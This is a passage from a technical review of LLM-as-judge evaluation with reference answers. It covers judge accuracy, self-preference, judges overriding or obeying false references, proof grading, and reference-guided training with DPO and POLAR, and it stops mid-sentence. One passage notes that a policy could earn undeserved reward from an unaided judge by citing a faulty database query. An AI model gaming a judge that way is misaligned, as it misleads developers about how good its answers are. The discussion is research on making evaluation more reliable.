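The "true" verdicts come from the same computed answers and tolerance rule that the judge received, so the 0.982 shows only that Opus 5.5 can apply a rule to a paragraph of text almost without error. The two Qwen models, given the same rule, often applied it incorrectly.

Without a reference, Opus 5.5's verdicts on questions about trends over time and comparisons between materials were close to chance, with a kappa of at most 0.09. With the reference, kappa was at least 0.90 on both types of question. Opus 5.5 could easily calculate a median, but it had no access to the records, and eight passages don't help much when the answer depends on hundreds of papers.

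By the earlier formula, Qwen3-14B without a reference would have to grade about 113 correct and 113 wrong responses before the difference between their average scores stood out clearly from chance. With the reference, it would need two of each. Opus 5.5 without a reference would need four of each, as long as its errors were independent.

Without a reference answer, how often Opus 5.5 accepted wrong answers depended on which system wrote them. Five of the six systems used retrieved text or no retrieval, and Opus 5.5 accepted between 6% and 11% of the wrong answers from the text-based ones. The sixth system could also query the database of devices, and Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers. Showing Opus 5.5 the queries and their results reduced this to 26.0%, because it could then spot some of the bugs, such as a query that computed a mean instead of a median. Showing it the reference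 answer reduced the rate to 0.8%. A policy trained against the unaided judge could therefore earn a lot of undeserved reward by citing a faulty query.

The small judges made a different mistake. Without references, both Qwen models ranked the system with no retrieval first, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Qwen3-14B had also written the responses for all six systems, so a bias toward its own text may have added to the error.

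### The errors that a reference removes

Judges without a reference answer often give credit for incorrect answers, as Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) found in tests across three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding the reference changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human graders on the sample that people checked. The 85% is a maximum, so it doesn't show how many verdicts typically change.

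Rating responses on a scale has a similar problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that ratings clustered near the top of the scale, since most responses look strong in isolation. The same judge also gave the same response different ratings on different runs.

However, judges without a reference are not always lenient. On the solar-cell questions, Opus 5.5 without a reference rejected 31% of correct responses and accepted 11% of wrong ones. A more capable judge may be stricter, but it still can't confirm a correct figure it has no way to derive.

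Another well-known error is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to overrate its own responses. The evidence on whether references cure it looks contradictory at first:

- Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong responses when grading their own work, and that a human reference narrowed the gap. Using the judge's own answer as the reference made the bias worse than having none.
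- *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers. Judges could also grade accurately on questions they had answered wrongly themselves.
- Zhou and colleagues found almost no change. A preference for its own responses could account for 43.3% of the errors of a judge without privileged information and 45.5% of the errors of a judge with it.

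These findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues measured self-preferring mistakes as a share of the errors that remained. If a reference reduces every kind of error by the same proportion, the judge makes fewer self-preferring mistakes, but their share stays the same. In the same comparison, the share of errors that a preference for long responses could explain fell from 73.3% to 63.6%, and the share that a preference for attractive formatting could explain fell from 20.0% to 9.1%.

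### Answers, guidelines and descriptions

A reference answer is one of several things a developer can show a judge. Zhou and colleagues compared several on Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images. Two models answered each question, and about five people and the judge rated which response was better and by how much. The researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the judge's ratings and the human average, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

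| What the judge received | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Grading guidelines | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Description of the image | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Reference answer and guidelines | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

Most of the improvement came from the reference answer. Guidelines by themselves hardly helped Flash, the smaller model, but they added 0.08 when it also had the answer. A guideline to value correctness over length is of little use to a judge that can't tell which response is correct.

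Gemini Pro with a reference did slightly better than an individual human rater, who had a correlation of 0.55 with the average. The design favours the judge in two ways. The human raters had also seen the reference answers, so a judge that used them was applying the same standard. Zhou and colleagues also describe having a language model write guidelines from the human ratings, which would give the judge a summary of the ratings it was supposed to predict.

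Their results on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of responses, come from giving the judge guidelines without reference answers. Gemini Pro drew up the guidelines for some categories from 20 rated examples, and the researchers wrote a guideline by hand for the rest. Gemini Pro's accuracy as a judge rose from 88.1% to 94.4%, close to the best reward models trained for the purpose. Flash improved from 82.1% to 88.0% overall, and from 63.5% to 77.2% on the subset of deliberately tricky chat questions. The guidelines probably helped by explaining what the benchmark counts as a better response, which is different from giving the judge the answer to a question.

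Experts compared 136 pairs of responses to Olympiad-level problems from MathOdyssey, and five judges graded the same pairs with and without the full worked solution. The solution raised every judge's correlation with the experts, by between 0.18 and 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most, from about 0.34 to 0.71. A program that checked only the final answers reached 0.60. So the final answer alone provides much of the useful information, and the reasoning helps when both responses are wrong but one is closer to being right.

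### Hints that make hard problems easier

Zhou and colleagues found a second use for the solutions, and this one gives part of the privileged information to the models under test. If a benchmark is so hard that every model scores near zero, it can't show which model is better. The researchers therefore asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn each worked solution into three hints that stop short of the final answer. One problem asks for the factors of −16x⁴ + x² + 2x + 1. The first hint only advises looking for a clever way to write the expression, the second points towards a difference of squares, and the third supplies it:

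−16x⁴ + x² + 2x + 1 = (x + 1)² − (4x²)²

On competition problems that Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro each solved less than 10% of the time, providing all three hints raised accuracy from almost zero to more than 80%. The two models differed most clearly with one or two hints and were hard to tell apart with none or all three.

The ranking of models also depended on the hints. GPT-4o matched or beat Gemini Pro on the original problems, but with all three hints even Gemini Flash beat GPT-4o by more than 30 percentage points. Scores on the easier versions therefore measure both how well a model solves problems and how well it uses help, so they can't simply replace scores on the originals.

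### Grading proofs

Proofs are a harder test of references because a correct proof may look nothing like the reference. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 435 model-written proofs for 145 competition problems. Experts scored them from 0 to 7, following a marking scheme for each problem that lists the steps that earn points. Six judges then scored the proofs with a reference solution, with the marking scheme, with both or with neither. The table gives the average distance from the experts' scores, in points:

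| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The reference solution reduced every judge's error, though negligibly for DeepSeek-R1, and by much less than a short answer does in other fields. With neither aid, all six judges scored the proofs too high, by an average of 0.9 points for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. With the reference solution, DeepSeek-R1 still scored them about 2.5 points too high, but its rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.10 to 0.29. When training compares responses within a group, more accurate ordering is more valuable than a more accurate average, because subtracting the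 group's mean reward cancels any excess in score that all the responses share.

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the solution did, which counts against Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that full solutions suit proofs better than checklists. But the comparison favours the scheme, because the experts had used it to produce the scores that the judges were meant to match. A language model also wrote each scheme from the reference solutions, so a judge given only the scheme still benefited indirectly from the solutions. Adding the solution to the scheme helped o3 and slightly hurt the other five judges, though most of these differences are within the margin of error.

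Some graders try to account for the variety of correct proofs. The system in *RefGrader* (2025) sorts several reference solutions into groups and grades each proof against the group most similar to it. This improved grading on most measures even without a marking scheme, and adding a scheme improved it further. A simpler approach, used in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), is to tell the judge in the grading prompt that the reference is "not necessarily the only valid solution".

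A proof judge with good references can be useful for choosing among proofs. Ma and colleagues built a judge from a strong model, reference solutions, marking schemes and repeated grading, and had it pick the best of 16 proofs for each problem. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 when a simple judge marked each proof right or wrong and 4.62 when human experts chose. The simple judge differed from this one in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the references.

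More recent evidence suggests that proof grading is still difficult. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs. Two human graders agreed with each other at 0.76 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades that closely. A proof made by adding errors to the reference solution should be easier to compare with it than a proof that takes another route, so this test may overstate the accuracy of judges that have the reference.

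### Where the gain is large and where it is small

A reference summary does not help a judge find errors in news summaries. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured judges' balanced accuracy on this task, which is the average of the share of faulty items they flagged and the share of sound ones they left alone. A judge with neither the article nor a reference scored 0.565, and one with a correct reference summary scored 0.552. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a fact missing from the reference may still be true. A judge given both the article and the reference summary did worse than one given the article alone, losing most of the precision gained from the article. But on questions with a single answer, a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, although that test was exploratory and part of the gain is mechanical.

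The studies use different measures, but several of these measures can be converted to discrimination, J. For balanced accuracy, and for accuracy on a set that is half correct and half incorrect, J = (2 × score) − 1.

| Task | Judge | J without reference | J with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar-cell statistics | Qwen3-14B | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Solar-cell statistics | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
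| Questions with one answer | Judge in Kumar and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| VerifyBench | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| VerifyBench | Qwen3-32B | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| VerifyBench | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| News summaries | Judge in Kumar and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.10 |

A reference answer helps most when the judge can't find the answer itself but can recognise it. Llama 3.2 3B is weak at both, so it gains little. A judge that can already solve the problem gains less than one that can't, but it still gains, perhaps because comparing two answers is less error-prone than solving the problem again. A judge also needs information as well as skill to solve a problem. Opus 5.5 is far more capable than GPT-4o, but it needed the reference on the solar-cell questions because it didn't have the records.

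Benchmark averages probably understate how much references help in training, where the useful questions are those the policy sometimes gets wrong. A judge about as capable as the policy will often be unable to answer those questions either, and Krumdick and colleagues found that unaided judges do little better than chance on questions they cannot answer.

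## When the reference misleads the judge

The gains in the last section came mostly from correct reference answers to questions with one right answer. A judge may override even such a reference because it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. If the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it will give wrong verdicts. A correct reference can also mislead the judge if it leaves out other good answers or gives only the result of a calculation.

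### When the judge overrides the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested what judges do when the reference contradicts their own knowledge. They took questions with known answers and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. For example, on a question asking for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell, an American actor.

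A language model wrote two short responses to each question, one to match each reference. The judge graded both responses against both references, giving four verdicts per question. It had to decide whether the response agreed with the reference, so it should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan" when given the swapped reference. The questions came from four public datasets. In a *random swap*, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset. In a *plausible swap*, it was a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5.

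Most of the thirteen judges tested were right well over 90% of the time when given correct references. The table shows results for seven of them on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random swaps.

| Judge | Accuracy, correct reference | Accepts the response that matches the swapped reference | Rejects the response with the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
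| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 98.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

When the reference was swapped for a false one, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It rejected nearly all answers, the true ones because they contradicted the reference and the matching ones because they were false. Its discrimination J, measured against the swapped reference, was about zero. Qwen2.5-72B often accepted the true answer despite the reference, and its J was −0.30. The "thinking" models, which reason at length before replying, accepted most of the matching answers, but the smaller one also accepted most of the true answers.

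Three further tests support Lee and colleagues' explanation that the judges rely too much on their own knowledge. When the swapped reference was the judge's own mistaken answer, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. Swapping in a famous person's name lowered accuracy more than swapping in an obscure one. Judges also followed the reference more readily on facts that change quickly, about which they probably had weaker beliefs.

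Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The figures are the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when the reference was swapped:

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Given examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
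| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning, with a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Only the explicit instruction helped in every column, and most of the problem remained. Having the judge reason first helped with plausible swaps but hurt with random swaps on SciQ. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had relied on its own knowledge. They suggest training judges on examples where the reference conflicts with the judge's knowledge, but did not test this.

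They conclude that larger models are no more reliable, which is true within some of the model families they tested. But GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. *Task Matters* (2025) also found GPT-4o rejecting responses that matched the reference but were factually wrong. It suggests that the newer GPT-5.2 may be worse, but its evidence comes from tasks other than judging.

### When the judge follows a wrong reference

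The opposite failure appears in physics marking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark responses to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The models marked with no solution, with the true solution, and with a false one made by a simple change to a correct solution, such as flipping a sign or multiplying by ten. With no solution, the average of the five models' marks differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available marks. The difference was 8.3% with the true solution and 31.6% with the false one.

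These judges probably followed the incorrect references because the errors were hard to detect. A judge can immediately reject the claim that Bing Russell is Mowgli's enemy, but it has to redo a calculation to find a wrong sign. The prompt also instructed the judges to grade strictly against the reference solution.

Yeadon and colleagues note that judges given false solutions still ranked responses fairly well (a correlation of 0.77 with the human marks). However, that ranking compares responses to different questions, while group-based training compares responses to the same question, where a false reference can put the wrong responses first.

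A judge that finds an error without a reference may pass the same solution when given a reference that supports the wrong conclusion. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked judges to check 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, for errors. For 82 solutions with wrong final answers, they told seven judges that the wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions in which the judges reported an error was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference. Claude Fable 5's rate fell from 83% with no reference to 19% with the false one. In 177 cases, a judge without a reference had identified the first wrong step exactly. With the false reference, the judge passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

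Wrong references also led judges to report errors that weren't there. When Yeadon and colleagues paired 50 sound solutions with wrong references, the rate of reported errors rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new reports, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the solution rather than the conclusion. A developer who read these explanations might think the judge had checked the physics.

### Whether a judge should obey

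Lee and colleagues argue that a judge's role is to apply the reference even when it contradicts what the judge learned in training. Facts change after training ends, so the judge may be out of date, and some datasets deliberately use answers that are false in the real world. Mistakes are also easier to fix when the judge follows the reference. Developers can correct a wrong reference once, but if a judge overrides references, its errors depend on what it learned in training and change when developers replace it.

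The argument against having the judge always follow the reference is that references are often wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with a reference that was incorrect or made no physical sense. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query questions. A judge that always follows the reference will reward these mistakes, even if it is capable of catching some of them.

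Which side is right in a given conflict depends on how often each source is correct. Suppose the reference is correct with probability q, the judge's own answer is correct with probability p, and their errors are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favour of the reference are

q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

so the judge should obey if q is greater than p. For the physics questions, q was about 0.84, and the three frontier models that wrote the solutions were right about 65% of the time. With p = 0.65, the odds are about 2.8 to 1 in favour of the reference. Obedience would be the better policy even with this faulty set of references, but about a quarter of these conflicts would still reveal a wrong reference. The estimate is rough, since an ambiguous question can mislead both the judge and the person who wrote the reference.

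Encouraging the judge to doubt the reference also makes a correct reference less useful. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight judges with the correct answer presented in two ways. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.637 without a reference, 0.796 when the prompt described the reference as correct, and 0.712 when it described the reference as unverified and not to be trusted, so the warning removed about half of the gain.

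A better solution is to check the references before training, then have the judge follow them. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) gives a small example. The researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the problems and official solutions from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. It found a few errors, which the researchers confirmed and corrected before running their experiments. They found no earlier public mention of these errors. Developers could check training references in a similar way by having a person review every question on which a strong model disagrees with the reference.

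### References that the judge wrote

When there is no reference, the judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as one. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with 11 judges on 21 tasks in *Do Before You Judge*. In the ordinary version, the prompt told the judge to solve the question and then assess the response. In the other version, the judge had already answered the question separately, and the prompt included that answer as the reference.

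Without the self-written reference, the judges accepted 11 to 22 percentage points more responses than they should have on MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Even when they had answered a question correctly themselves, they often accepted a wrong response to it. On those questions, the self-written reference raised their F1 scores from a range of 0.46 to 0.75 to a range of 0.78 to 0.97. It seems to have made the judges use knowledge they already had.

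When the judge's own answer was wrong, its verdicts got worse. On MMLU Pro as a whole, self-written references helped judges that could correctly answer more than about half the questions and hurt the others. Lin and colleagues warn that this threshold will vary between datasets. Krumdick and colleagues' results fit the same pattern.

If the judge simply compares each response with its own answer, then on a question it got wrong, it rejects every correct response and accepts any response with the same mistake, so J is zero or negative. Suppose the judge answers 60% of questions correctly, and 30% of wrong responses to the other questions share its mistake. If correct and wrong responses are spread evenly over the questions, the judge accepts 60% of the correct ones and 12% of the wrong ones, so its overall J is 0.48. But on the 40% of questions it got wrong, J is −0.3, and the update for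 each of those questions would push the policy towards the judge's mistake. The problem is likely to be worse if the policy and the judge come from the same model family, because they may make the same mistakes.

Lin and colleagues recommend the method for questions where correct answers are expensive to obtain and the judge is known to be good at the subject, but a reference adds least on those questions.

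### One right answer among several

A correct reference can make a judge too strict. In the physics-marking study, Yeadon and colleagues counted the cases where all five judges agreed on a mark and the human markers gave the opposite one. Giving the judges the true solution reduced undeserved full marks from 13 to 2 but increased undeserved zeros from 9 to 12. One question was how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard American football field. The reference was 9.4 yards, and the judges rejected 9.361 yards. Another question was roughly how many books fit in a library. The reference, 600,000, is one reasonable estimate, but it doesn't show the judge how far another estimate can differ and still be acceptable.

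Experts can also disagree about the right value. One question in Humanity's Last Exam depends on the maximum number of load cycles in a formula for metal fatigue. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a sound solution that uses one million could receive no credit. Yeadon and colleagues removed the question from their study.

In legal question answering, the judge in *Beyond Case Law* disagreed with human graders on 11.7% of responses. In nearly all of these cases, 10.8% of all responses, the judge rejected a correct answer. This happened mainly when the official answer was short and the response gave more specific details, which the judge treated as departures from the reference.

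Fixed programs can also reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a widely used checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. The most common causes of these rejections were differences in language, format and notation.

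For essays, there may be no good enough reference. Yeadon and colleagues had five people and five models mark 55 sets of short physics essays. The human markers' rankings hardly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.05. The table compares the average of the models' marks with the average of the human marks.

| What the judges received | Average difference, out of 100 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
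| Essays only | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| A guide to the expected content | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| The guide and five marked examples | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The marked examples brought the models' marks much closer to the human average, but the models still couldn't rank the essays as people did. They had learned what marks people usually give, which would be useless in group-based training, where only the differences between responses matter.

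*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reviews similar findings for creative work and argues that experts disagree because their standards differ, not because they are careless. *HREF* (2024) found that human-written references can improve judges in some categories, but people agreed less with each other on brainstorming, open questions and summaries, and judges also agreed less with people on these tasks.

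One remedy is to stop grading responses on whether they match the reference, which leaves room for a response that is better than the reference. *QUEST* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, has the judge score the policy's report and a reference report separately against the same rubric. The reference shows the judge what a given level of quality should score, and a report with a different structure can still beat it. When the developers removed the reference, about half of the responses scored close to the maximum. *FinTradeBench* (2026), a test of financial reasoning, has its judge check facts against evidence from the relevant date instead of against a model answer.

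### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Another response to the lease question could give the correct expense of $7,875 but wrongly claim that Abigail can spread the payments evenly because the lease is short-term. Under the accounting standard, a short-term lease lasts twelve months or less, and Abigail's lasts two years. She can spread the payments only because telephones are low-value assets. A judge with only the final figure would accept this response, and the policy might then apply the same false rule to a two-year lease on a building.

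Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined correct answers from a small model trained to get final answers right. They found six kinds of faulty reasoning:

- generalising from a few cases without proof;
- making an error that does not affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|;
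- ignoring a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that it isn't zero;
- assuming something convenient that happens to be true, such as that a triangle is equilateral;
- reaching the right number by coincidence, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4;
- jumping to the correct answer after steps that do not lead to it, which they call a "miracle step".

Some of the miracle steps may come from memorized answers. When Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also describes a model that answered a competition problem correctly without showing any calculations.

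How common these faults are depends on the model and the questions. Mang and colleagues tested stronger models on 32 questions that the small model had only ever answered correctly by faulty reasoning. The share of correct answers with faulty reasoning ranged from 4 out of 29 for GPT-5 to 12 out of 25 for o4-mini. These rates are probably higher than usual, because the researchers chose questions that had already produced this fault. Yeadon and colleagues, who did not select their physics questions this way, found a false step in 24 (16%) of 154 solutions with correct answers. Most of these errors were in side remarks, abandoned attempts or details that did not affect the result. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two solutions.

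The reference answer did not help judges find these 24 errors. When judges had the reference, the share of solutions with wrong answers in which they reported an error rose by an average of 30 percentage points. For solutions with correct answers but faulty steps, the share fell by 8 points, although the margin of error includes no change. The prompt had warned judges that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. A program that only compared final answers would have detected none of the 24 errors but still scored 0.888 on balanced accuracy, higher than the judges' average of 0.796.

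A full solution or a rubric gives the judge something to compare the steps with. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a rubric for each problem and trained a small judge to apply it. The judge's F1 score for detecting faulty reasoning was 0.69. A similar-sized model that received only a list of common faults scored 0.55, and a reward model trained to score individual steps scored 0.38. Gemini also produced the scores used to train the rubric judge, so part of the advantage may come from Gemini's ability rather than the rubrics.

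### Where references come from

All of these remedies assume that somebody can supply a good reference. The main sources differ in cost and in the kinds of error they introduce:

| Source | Example | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write the answer | BFF-Bench | About an hour per question | Experts make mistakes and may omit other valid answers |
| A model writes it and people check it | GPT-4o's checked answers in Krumdick and colleagues' tests | Time to check | People may miss a convincing error |
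| A program computes it from data the policy can't see | The solar-cell questions | Building the program and the data | One bug can affect many answers |
| Events reveal it later | A patient's condition three weeks after surgery | Waiting | Chance affects the outcome |
| The judge writes it | Lin and colleagues' method | One more response from the judge | Fails on questions the judge can't answer |

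Expert answers take too long to write for the largest training runs. One DeepSeek run used about 333,000 questions, counting repeats. If every question were new and took an hour to prepare, the work would take one person more than 160 years. Using each question ten times would reduce this to about 17 years. Checking a model's answers may be faster.

Computed answers are the easiest to produce in large numbers, because a program can generate thousands of questions and answers once it is built. The program can also hold information that neither the policy nor the judge has, such as the records of the solar cells or the rules that generated an artificial dataset. But such programs cover only questions with computable answers, which excludes most legal advice and essays.

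Outcomes can reveal answers that no expert could have given when the policy responded, but a single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a prediction. If a doctor correctly estimates that each of a group of patients has an 80% chance of recovering, about one in five still won't recover. The judge needs many predictions and their outcomes to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one.

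### Problems nobody has solved

Some unsolved problems don't need a reference. If the task is to factor a large number, a program can check the proposed factors by multiplying them. If the policy writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker can verify each step. An experiment can also supply an answer that nobody knew in advance, though it takes time and money.

Other problems, like Wei's example of a healthy new diet, have no such check. A self-written reference doesn't help here, because a judge that can't solve the problem will compare responses with its own wrong answer. Model-written rubrics have the same limit. Mang and colleagues discarded every problem on which Gemini's solution disagreed with the known answer, so their method needs both a known answer and a model that can reach it. Debate and more capable judges are still options, but neither provides the certainty of a known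 answer.

Developers can also train the policy on solved problems and hope that its skill carries over to unsolved ones. The references then help only indirectly, and developers can't use them to check the policy's answers to the unsolved problems.

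## Training a policy with a judge that sees the answer

The accuracy figures so far come from judges grading fixed sets of responses. To measure how much reference answers help in training, researchers have to train two policies in the same way, except that only one policy's judge sees the references.

### Two prompts for open-ended requests

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, made this comparison for ordinary chat requests, which rarely have a single right answer. Their judge is a prompted language model that reads two responses and picks the better one. They wrote two prompts for it:

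- *RefEval* presents the reference as an effective and factually correct answer. The judge must decide which response follows the instruction better, check facts against the reference, consider how closely each response matches it, and mark down material that goes beyond it.
- *RefMatch* simply asks which response is more similar to the reference. Shared words or formatting don't count if the response fails to do what the instruction asks.

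Shi and colleagues tested 11 open models as judges on 1,385 pairs of responses that people had compared. GPT-4o wrote the references. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people, averaged over five datasets, alongside results for two older prompts that supply a reference but include little instruction on how to use it.

| Prompt | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| From LLMBar, an earlier test of judges | 72.3% | 74.0% |
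| From HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, RefMatch | 73.7% | 77.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, RefEval | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The instructions mattered about as much as the reference. Weak judges gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6% with RefEval, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

GPT-4o gained almost nothing from references it had written itself. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4% after an expert improved 23 of those references. But all 23 came from cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so the revisions had little chance of lowering its score.

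### From verdicts to a trained policy

Shi and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write a reference for each of 60,000 requests, at a total cost of about $40. They then trained two much smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned to imitate the references, so they were hidden from the policy only in the sense that its prompt did not include them when it wrote responses.

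In the second stage, the model wrote five responses to each request. A copy of the same model then acted as the judge, with the reference in its prompt, and compared all ten possible pairs. The responses with the best and worst records became a training pair for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs without computing a reward for each response. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, DPO minimises

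loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here p is the probability that the policy gives a response, p₀ is that probability before this stage, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training makes w twice as likely and l half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626.

The researchers tested the policies on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a strong language model compares each response with one from GPT-4. A policy's score is roughly the percentage of comparisons it wins.

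| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation of the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO by word overlap with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO with a reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then DPO with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
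| Imitation, then DPO with a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The policies trained with RefEval beat pure imitation by 16.5 to 21.2 points, but the reference-free judge produced most of that gain too. The reference added 2.3 to 5.6 points, and the smallest difference is within the margin of error. These differences may understate the reference's value, because the reference-free judge had also been trained on the references in the first stage. But DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so a policy could score higher just by writing more like DeepSeek-V3.

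When a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the references, Llama trained with RefEval still outscored Llama trained with the reference-free judge, by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. It is unclear why weaker references would help so much more on Arena-Hard than DeepSeek-V3's did. With DeepSeek-V3's references, both policies gained substantially on coding and maths. On creative tasks, Qwen gained less, but Llama still gained considerably.

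### Scoring closeness to a reference

RefMatch uses a general-purpose model to judge similarity. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a reward model, POLAR, specifically for this task. POLAR takes a request, a reference response and the policy's response, and returns a higher score the more alike the two responses are.

Their argument starts from a standard result. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting point, and under that penalty the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

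p₀(response) × exp(reward / β)

where p₀ is the starting probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Choosing a reward therefore amounts to choosing a target policy. Dou and colleagues reasoned that a reward model could learn to tell policies apart first and learn human preferences later.

The first phase needs no human labels. One language model writes two responses to a request, A₁ and A₂, and a different model writes a third, B₁. With A₁ as the reference, POLAR learns to score A₂ above B₁ by minimising

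−log σ(R(A₁, A₂) − R(A₁, B₁))

In the second phase, people rank three responses to the same request. The best one serves as the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst.

Dou and colleagues used POLAR to train four policies and tested them on 20 benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B improved from an average of 47.4 to 56.3, compared with 49.6 when it trained with WorldPM, a reward model ten times larger that scored responses without references. POLAR differs from WorldPM in other ways too, so a second experiment is more informative. It trained the policy InternLM3-8B, which starts at 56.5, with three versions of the reward model in two sizes:

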